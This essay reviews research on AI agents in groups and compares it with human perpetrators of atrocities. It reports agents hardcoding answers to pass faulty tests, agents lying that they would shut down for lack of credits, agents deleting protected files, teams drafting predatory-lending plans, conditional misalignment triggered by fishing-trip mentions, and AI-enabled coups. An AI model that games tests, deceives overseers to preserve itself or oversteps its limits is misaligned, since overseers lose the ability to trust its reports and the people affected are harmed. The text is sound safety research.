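In the consulting teams, agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote up the result. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion, which makes it less likely that role-playing alone explains the difference between the teams and the single agent. Another language model then graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave.

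With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams did. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that tried to answer the client. The teams did better on the client's business goals. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also found the teams less ethical, though by a somewhat smaller margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the model grader gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

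In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a regional bank asked how to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent recognised that the most profitable approach was predatory lending and instead proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It also drafted compliance plans that would minimise regulators' scrutiny.

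The transcripts suggest why the teams did worse. An agent whose job was to search the web or project revenue seldom considered whether the whole plan was acceptable, whereas a single agent had to think about all of it. Agents with broader roles raised objections by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later emails. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mainly from agents willing to help. Shen and colleagues noticed these patterns by reading transcripts rather than by counting cases, so it is hard to say how much of the gap they explain.

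The gap also depended on the model. With the later Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's GPT models showed little difference between teams and single agents, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, so it had little room to fall. Shen and colleagues built 90 different consulting teams, with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command, and found that the structure made only a slight difference.

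### Nobody checks the whole system

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap by repeating the two software tasks with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In the sepsis task, the agents wrote a program that decided which of 100 patients to treat. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis and would die if the program missed it. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases cost at least $1,445 per patient. The budget covered only 14 treatments, which left at least half the cases untreated. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. In the news task, it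 was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Drop in safety score, sepsis task (percentage points) | Drop in safety score, news task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12–17 |

The drops are relative to a single agent running on the same model. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest drop on one task and the smallest on the other. So a good result for one agent, or even one team, is a poor guide to what a team will do on a different task.

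Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a harm because others could act. They had another Claude model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but left it alone because it came from somebody else's part of the program.

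Averaged over the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team did. The gap was 18 points among runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program. It fell to 17 after also accounting for whether any had noticed the harm, and to 4 after also accounting for whether any had tried to fix it. Most of the gap seems to come from agents that knew about a problem and did not act.

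This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. A run in which the agents happened to be cautious might have both more repairs and a more cautious program from the start. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for everything it recorded. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

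### Which remedies worked

The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with a safety lead. Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe and gave every programmer a copy. The manager also made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, teams with both measures caught 32 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams, which put them slightly ahead of single agents. The safety lead alone added 26 points on average, though it worked unevenly on two of the models, and the written requirements alone added 15.

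The two measures seem to work differently. About three-quarters of the lead's effect disappears once the analysis controls for testing, noticing and fixing, so the lead probably helped by getting someone to do these things. Only 6 percent of the document's effect disappears in the same analysis. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work.

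Several more obvious remedies were less reliable. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Shen and colleagues had already seen reviewers run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably work either, perhaps because each agent shared that duty with seven others and could still leave it to them.

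*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which restricting whom agents could ask for help hardly changed the rate of harm. The agents had to send certain requests through an administrator, and they stopped asking one another directly. But agents in charge of a shared resource acted on requests they saw in a common channel.

Combining the document with the lead also worked fairly well in the news task, where only Opus 4.6 fell well below its single-agent score, by 8 points. In consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised a team's score above a single agent's. However, all of these teams ran on Claude models, and a safety lead's effectiveness is limited by the model in that role.

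### One agent for each person

Agents that work for different people can also interfere with each other. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes before a deadline. The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four.

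In the budget scenarios, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, and a team whose members could message one another achieved 30 percent. Agents in larger teams were much less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents in teams of four acted at least once, or between two and three per team on average, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two per team.

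GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging the agents only by the group's total would reward it.

The clinic scenarios resemble the sepsis task. Urgent patients needed an appointment that day, which meant moving somebody else's. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams on Opus 5 often failed to book the appointment in time, although in 80 percent of the failures some agent had all the facts by the end. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to act on what they heard from any caller, to book before ending the call and not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a visit that day. These instructions raised the success rate of teams on Opus 5 across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the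 coordinator's 84.3.

Most of this is poor coordination rather than misconduct, since an agent that waits for others to act has usually broken no rule. A coordinator also has the advantage of receiving every request itself. Still, the results are further evidence that agents in a group can fail to do things that a single agent would have done. A team lead helped in the budget scenarios too.

### A teammate that cheats

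None of these experiments shows whether one agent's misconduct spreads to others. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested this with 420 teams in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers wrote. Every agent had a small programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so code that followed the instructions could not pass all five. The agents were also told that their three previous attempts had failed. In some teams, the fourth member said it had cheated to pass the faulty test and that everyone did so. In others, it said it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

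| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

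Overall, a cheating teammate raised cheating slightly and an honest one lowered it somewhat more. Both differences come mostly from DeepSeek, whose cheating rate changed a great deal, while the Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. Timing explains part of this pattern, because the fourth agent spoke only after the others had run their tests once. By then, 86 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written the expected answer into their code, so it was too late for a teammate to influence that choice.

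The excuse that cheating was normal spread along with the cheating itself. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 percent of those that had heard from a cheating teammate called it normal practice in their own words, compared with 3.4 percent of those with a silent one. They often described cheating as the custom of a group they had only just joined. One Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although only one teammate had said so.

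Agents that disapproved rarely said so to the agent that cheated. The Claude agents reported the cheating agent to the user in about nine out of ten cases, but only two of them replied to it in the team chat. The other models reported it in at most a fifth of cases.

### How a group gets stuck against its own leaning

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied conformity in a much simpler setting, which they could describe mathematically. A group of agents, usually 50 copies of one model, chose between two opinions, such as supporting renewable energy or supporting fossil fuels. At each step the software picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others currently supported and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice. The researchers tested nine models and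 100 pairs of opinions.

They measured the balance of opinion by m, the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 when everybody supports A, −1 when everybody supports B and 0 when the group is evenly split. In almost every case, the probability that an agent chose A followed the same formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. β measures conformity, meaning how sharply an agent responds to the majority, and h is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours A. Because the formula adds h to m, a leaning of 0.2 in a group of 50 has the same effect as five agents switching from B to A. If β is 2 and the group is evenly split, an agent with that leaning chooses A 69 percent of the time.

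An agent chooses A with probability P and B with probability 1 − P, so its choices average out at 2P − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group settles when this average matches the balance it already has:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If the model leans towards A, the equation always has a solution with a majority for A. The group can get stuck against this leaning if there is also a stable solution with a majority for B. On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal line on which both sides of the equation are equal. The line has a slope of 1, and the curve has a slope of β at its steepest point. If β is 1 or less, they cross only once, and the group always returns to a majority for A.

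If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable, one with most agents for A and the other with most for B. The middle crossing is a tipping point, and the group moves away from it in whichever direction it is pushed. A stronger leaning brings the tipping point and the stable majority for B closer together, until they merge and disappear. At that moment the curve only just touches the line, so its slope there is 1:

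β(1 − m²) = 1, and therefore m = −√(1 − 1/β)

Putting this value of m back into the equation for a settled group gives the leaning at which the majority for B disappears:

h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. At that level of conformity, a group can override any leaning weaker than 0.27.

A leaning of 0.2 is below that limit. In a group of 50 with β = 2, the tipping point is at about 36 supporters of B. If fewer agents than that support B at the start, the group tends to drift to near-unanimity for A. If more do, it settles with about 47 agents for B, although every agent leans towards A. As in Granovetter's crowds, the same individuals can end up in opposite states. A long run of chance choices could move a group on the wrong side of the tipping point back across it, but that may take an extremely long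 time. With a leaning of 0.3, the group would return to A from any starting point.

The researchers started groups with 95 percent of the agents on the side the model did not favour, and the formula predicted fairly accurately which groups would get stuck. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs were in the range where groups can get stuck, compared with about 60 percent for a Gemini model and 30 percent for one of OpenAI's models.

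The same mathematics explains why a group can stay shifted after the agents that pushed it have left. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported B to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents saw a list with more and more support for B, and most of them switched. When the 35 left, their entries disappeared from the list and the ordinary agents had no memory of them. But most of the ordinary agents now supported B, so each still saw a majority for B and chose it again. On energy policy, where the model's leaning was too strong to override, even 225 added agents shifted the group only while they stayed.

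De Marzo and colleagues call the shifted groups misaligned, meaning only that they hold the opposite opinion from the one they would reach from an even split. One of the pairs of opinions is cats and dogs, and neither preference violates any developer's standards. The agents also had only the list to go on, with no arguments, facts or consequences to consider. Conformity probably has more influence in this setting than it would on an agent with a job and instructions for doing it.

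### Objections that agents keep to themselves

In the opinion experiment, the agents had no private view apart from the model's leaning. People in a group often have private views and may hide them because each thinks he is the only one who disagrees, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Some of the policemen at Józefów may have done this.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied discussions among 20 AI agents. The prompts told 16 of them that they privately opposed a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week, and the other four that they supported it. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64 and 94 percent of the opponents did not oppose the policy when they spoke in the group.

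However, the prompts had included an instruction for these opponents to fit in and a description of the rest of the group as supportive. YS repeated the experiment without either, and the rates were still between 52 and 92 percent. The agents were therefore unlikely to have been only following instructions to conform. But the prompts still identified who had endorsed the policy, and YS had asked for scenarios in which these endorsements made dissent risky.

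The measure was also crude. A program counted favourable and unfavourable words and scored neutral statements as conforming, so it could count an agent that raised a mild practical question as conforming. For one model's output, human raters agreed with the program 82 percent of the time and found more conformity than it did. DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed more after YS removed the pressure from its prompt, which is hard to explain if the prompts and the scoring worked as intended.

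YS then had one agent say openly that it had serious concerns and ask whether it was the only one. On seven of the eight models, open opposition rose sharply in at most about a quarter of the scenarios, while on GPT-4o it did so in 48 percent. Saying that several others had privately shared the same concerns worked much better on Llama 3.3 70B, raising the share of scenarios with a sharp rise from 9 to 47 percent, but nothing YS tried had an effect on Kimi-K2.7. On the three models that YS questioned, agents who opposed the policy also underestimated how much of the group agreed with them. Opponents made up 80 percent of the group, but their average estimates were 66, 49 and 42 percent.

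### Experiments in which harm grows

All of these experiments measure either opinions or how agents handle a single task with a trade-off or a temptation. They do not show whether a group that causes a small harm in one round will cause a larger one in the next, as Staub's continuum of destruction would predict. A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing this.

Some of these experiments raise the harm step by step but test only one agent. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 models in the position of Milgram's teacher, with 12 levels of shock and a scripted experimenter who insisted that they continue. Most models reached or nearly reached the highest level, often while expressing distress. Some refusals did not count because they were not in the required format, and the software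 repeated the prompt until the model gave a valid answer. Like Milgram's results, theirs cannot show how much the small steps mattered. Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* describes a similar Israeli study, in which nearly 80 percent of the models gave a shock they supposedly believed to be fatal and later judged this wrong.

CaML's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes another test of escalation, in which AI managers could put pressure on a subordinate model that refused to carry out a task. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models did not make threats or pretend that the task had succeeded. The test involved only one manager and one subordinate, with no colleagues who might join in or object.

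Other researchers have put groups of agents under pressure that grew on a fixed schedule, whatever the agents did. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) placed five Claude agents in a simulated residence whose management made increasingly harsh demands over 15 turns, ending with a decision to expel somebody into the freezing cold. Fukui mainly measured the agents' language and how far they withdrew into private monologue, and found more withdrawal under a hidden coordinator than under a visible leader. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) used a similar schedule with ten agents, and its design did not require any of them to produce harmful content.

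*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a design in which agents decide over many rounds whether to break the rules, for example by colluding, and see what the others chose and gained in earlier rounds. This design can show misconduct spreading through a group, but it can't show the misconduct becoming more serious if agents face the same choice in every round.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups repeatedly divided points among themselves and others. When the agents could also keep points, their favouritism towards their own group increased with the number of rounds they had spent together, up to 20, and then levelled off. Favouritism over points is very different from violence, and if each unfair act always led to a worse one, the favouritism would be expected to keep growing. The paper also cites an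 audit which found that most reported group effects in societies of language models vanish or reverse under proper controls.

*Emergence World* (2026) is a simulated town in which agents live for many days and can steal, threaten, fight and burn down buildings. In a town of Grok agents, fighting broke out within hours, and chains of retaliation continued for the whole run. In a town with several different models, a Gemini agent called Flora burned 3 buildings on the fourth day, 12 on the twelfth and 56 in total. A Claude agent called Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in a town of Claude agents, but in the mixed town Kade threatened Flora once, after Flora had twice burned Kade's home and the library.

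Harm grew in the mixed town because of the agents' own choices. But one agent caused most of the growth, and it might have burned more and more buildings whatever its neighbours did. Kade's single threat is very little evidence that badly behaved neighbours change a well-behaved agent. The threat was also a fairly restrained response to two arson attacks on Kade's home.

To test for escalation, researchers would have to let a group of agents decide in each round how much harm to do, starting with something trivial. They would need to compare this group with single agents making the same decisions, and with groups that face the worst option in the first round. They could then move some agents to a new group, give only half of them a record of what they had done, and see which ones continued to do harm.

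## Which parts of the human pattern could recur in AI populations

Browning, Goldhagen and Staub wrote about people, and nobody knows how far their explanations apply to AI agents, so any implications for agents are inferences. If one of the explanations did apply, developers would have to take it into account when testing agents before using them in large numbers.

### What a test would have to cover

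For a language model, disposition means the weights, the numbers set during training that are the same in every copy. If a model's conduct depends mainly on its disposition, testing one copy would tell a developer nearly everything about the rest, whereas testing one policeman reveals little about the other 499. The cheating experiment by Ozer and colleagues partly fits this account, since some models always cheated and others never did, whatever a teammate said.

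If the situation matters more, developers can learn little about a group by testing a single agent. They would have to test whole teams, with the roles and messages those teams will have in deployment. The experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues are some evidence for this, because the same models often behaved worse in teams than alone.

If harmful acts make later ones more likely, testing an agent only at the start gives little evidence of how it will behave later. An agent might pass on its first day and behave badly after a week of small violations, so developers would also have to test agents that already have such a history.

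Conduct may well depend on all three. In the simulated towns of *Emergence World*, agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4 percent in the town with several models. Their neighbours' restraint may explain the drop, or they may have had less to retaliate against. The mixed town also had three agents running on the same Gemini model, which broke the rules in 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 percent of their actions, so testing one of them would not have predicted the behaviour of the other two well. Each town was run only once, however, so chance could account for some of these differences.

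### Five hundred copies

In a large group of people, somebody usually refuses. If each member of a battalion of 500 has a 0.1 probability of refusing an order, and they all decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. If they all decide alike, it is 0.9. On average 50 members refuse in both cases, but in the second case either everybody refuses or nobody does.

Real groups fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that the battalion is divided into blocks of equal size, that everyone in a block makes the same decision, and that the blocks decide independently.

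| Independent blocks | Chance that nobody refuses | Chance that all 500 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 10⁻²³ | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |
| 20 | 12% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

The policemen at Józefów were not fully independent, since they watched one another. Copies of one model probably lie much closer to the bottom row. They don't always act identically, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, and recorded whether the model refused, complied or partly complied. The decision varied across the 20 runs on 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model. Decisions varied most on requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all on those about self-harm, so copies seem to agree most where training has given them a clear answer.

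Even if a model gives the same answer in 20 test runs, 500 copies of it may not all agree. If a model refuses a given order 1 percent of the time, 20 runs will contain no refusal in about four cases out of five, but 500 copies will almost certainly include at least one that refuses. For the same reason, a short test can easily miss rare misconduct that will appear in a large population.

Although disagreement among copies protects against harm that needs them all to cooperate, it makes harm that one agent can do alone more likely. If a model refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten, somebody who sends it to ten copies has a 65 percent chance that at least one complies.

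An organisation could use models from several developers, but the models may be less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

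Their simulation of hiring is closer to the problem of refusal, because an applicant needs only one firm to disagree with the others to get an interview. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20 percent got none. Some of this agreement was presumably justified, since some applicants did not suit the job.

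Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied seven models as traders. They measured how far each model's trades departed from what the gap between an asset's price and its true value would predict. If departures have variance σ² for a single model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

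The first term shrinks as the number of models, N, grows, but the second does not. In the data, the variance was 0.021 for one model, and adding more models could not reduce it below 0.010, about half. The correlation was higher among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. But there were only seven models, and the 21 pairs they form overlap, so this trend is less certain than it appears from the statistics.

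Correlated behaviour was not always harmful. In a simulated market where the agents all ran on one model, prices followed the true value more closely than they did with random traders. But when every agent read the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But unexpected events surprise any sensible forecaster, so human experts would make correlated errors too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline the analyst chooses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says correlated failures are possible among agents built on one model, but finds little evidence of them so far in deployed systems. These studies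 concern exam answers, job applicants, trades and forecasts. Models could be more or less alike in which orders they refuse.

### How an agent could change through its own acts

A policeman who had shot someone carried the experience to the next village. A language model's weights normally don't change while it works, so an agent's past acts can influence it only through text it rereads or through further training.

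The most direct channel is the agent's working context, the text a model reads before each step, which usually includes a record of what it has already done. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, wrote 100 short scenarios in which the agent had supposedly done three harmful things. In one, it had joined a chat about leaked exam papers, bought a set and studied from it. The model then chose between two safe actions and two harmful ones, one continuing the misconduct and one making it worse. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose a harmful action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76 percent of the scenarios. Gemini's figure fell to 47 percent when the options appeared in a different order. The result shows that a history of misconduct does not always lead a model to continue it. It is weaker evidence that the history caused Gemini's choices, since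 Gemini might also have chosen harmful actions after a harmless history.

Even a correct action can lead an AI agent to a later violation. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on queues of ten requests, such as deleting files. The seventh item was off limits, for instance because a legal order still protected the file. In half of the queues, the third item had once had the same protection but had lost it, so the agent was allowed to delete it. In the other half, the third item was an ordinary file.

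All 13 models broke the rule more often after the look-alike item, though for two of them the difference could have been chance. The share of runs without a violation fell by 0.3 to 47.5 percentage points. When the researchers rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have skipped the look-alike, it was more likely to skip the protected item too. When they sent the same request in ten fresh sessions, the most affected model deleted or released the protected item at least once in about three-quarters of cases.

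Unlike the perpetrators on Staub's continuum, these agents had done nothing wrong before the violation. When Tian and colleagues asked models for a verdict, most wrote that the protected item was allowed. Stating each item's status next to it removed at least 87 percent of the effect, which looks more like a mistake about the facts than a change of attitude.

Other work suggests that departures from an expected course can build up. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), the chance that a tool call would leave the usual path rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1 percent, if the previous call had left it. That study examined failed tasks, not misconduct. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that seldom broke a rule immediately. They ran into one obstacle after another, began to describe the rule as a guideline, and then broke it. When the prompt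 conveyed no urgency, they reached the same dead end and refused. This account comes from reading cases, so it cannot show how common the sequence is.

Shared files are a second channel, and they can outlast the agent that wrote them. In the software teams that Srinivasan and colleagues built, agents could not see one another's conversations but shared a directory. If one agent left behind a faulty test or a note excusing a shortcut, a new agent could start relying on it, even if that agent had done nothing wrong before. Replacing the agents would then not be enough to reset the group. The opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues show that a group can stay in a shifted state even when its agents have no memory.

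### Training on small misdeeds

Further training can change the model itself. In 2025, researchers found that GPT-4o, after further training on only insecure computer code, sometimes gave violent or dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It is the closest known counterpart in AI to Staub's claim that small harms prepare people for greater ones, though the change comes from a developer's training process rather than the agent's own reflection.

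Cheating can have the same effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model by trial and error on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. It soon cheated almost every time. It also scored worse on tests of other misconduct, including whether it would frame a colleague for breaking trading rules or use blackmail to stop a planned monitoring system.

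When researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but it behaved no worse on the other tests than models that had never learned to cheat. This method is called inoculation prompting. The result resembles Staub's idea that people judge themselves mainly by acts that nobody made them do. The likeness may be superficial, since training can change a model's weights without involving anything like a self-image.

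Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model's answers then favored cheating, even under challenge. But after it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misconduct across the training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. A model's answers about an act are therefore a poor guide to how the act will change it. Inoculation prompting may be unreliable too, because Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

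Some countermeasures hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Diluting harmful data with harmless data, inoculation prompting, and later training on harmless conversations all reduced misconduct overall, but the resulting models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when something in a request resembled their training.

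Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that these results are partly predictable. They measured how far the original model's internal representation of a question was from that of the harmful training data. The greater the distance, the less harmful the answers were after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. They calculated this on groups of questions, so single questions are harder to predict than the figure suggests. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern, which counts against the popular idea that training gives the model an evil personality.

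The kind of misconduct varies as well. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. A developer who tracked only the overall rate might miss a sharp rise in deception.

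None of these experiments involved groups. But if a developer trained a new model on records of agents' work in which unnoticed cheating had been rewarded, the resulting change in behavior would reach every copy of the model at once, whereas the policemen of Battalion 101 had to change one man at a time.

### What agents need not share with people

Some parts of the human pattern will probably not recur, because an agent need not have a career, a fear of death or an inherited hatred of a minority. Guards at S-21 could not escape the threat of execution, but a developer can leave threats out of an agent's environment.

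Developers can also reintroduce such pressures by accident. The agents in Emergence World needed credits to keep running. The town of Claude agents had no thefts, assaults or arson, but the researchers verified 18 cases of deception there, more than in any other town. In almost all of them, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the ledger showed that it still had some. A rule that made survival depend on credits was enough to produce these lies, and nothing here shows that the agents were afraid.

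Researchers can run the same team of AI agents a hundred times from the same starting point and change one thing, such as whether agents may decline a task privately or only in front of the others. This was never possible with human killers such as the men at Józefów, who were offered the chance to decline in front of one another. Developers can also stop a group, clear its files and start again, and they can assign roles, including a safety lead like those that helped the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' study.

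Some faults are fairly easy to correct once found. Tian and colleagues retrained 12 of their 13 models on queues that paired a protected item with a look-alike, and the share of runs without a violation rose to nearly 100 percent in all 12. Finding the fault is harder, because a test on ordinary questions would not have revealed the poisoned recipes.

### Replacing people who might refuse

AI could also make human atrocities easier by taking over the work of people who might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that those who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, stall or warn somebody. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials and obeyed only the leader, a small group could take and hold power without them. The same reasoning applies to mass killing, which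 has so far needed thousands of guards, drivers and clerks.

Losing people who might refuse would matter, even though the men who refused at Józefów were easy to replace and did not save the village. Leaders never give some orders because they expect too many people to refuse, and those cases leave no massacre for historians to study. People also leak plans, and the Bulgarian deputies could intervene in 1943 only because somebody had leaked the plan for the deportations.

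A better reply is that developers can build AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend. The similarity of copies would then be an advantage, because an officer whose order was refused could not find a more willing copy among the 500.

Whether this works depends largely on who controls the models. A leader with access to the weights might train the refusals away or switch to a model that never had them, probably in far less time than winning over 500 policemen would take. The law is also an uncertain standard, because the people who plan an atrocity often control the state. A system that checked only for proper authority might have accepted the order that Trapp passed on at Józefów. Developers could instead forbid some acts outright, such as killing unarmed civilians, but somebody would still have to decide which acts to forbid, and a mistake would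 affect every copy of the model.

Keeping people in some of the posts would preserve a few independent decisions. This would help only if the operation could not go ahead without those people and the leader could not fill their posts with people already known to be willing.
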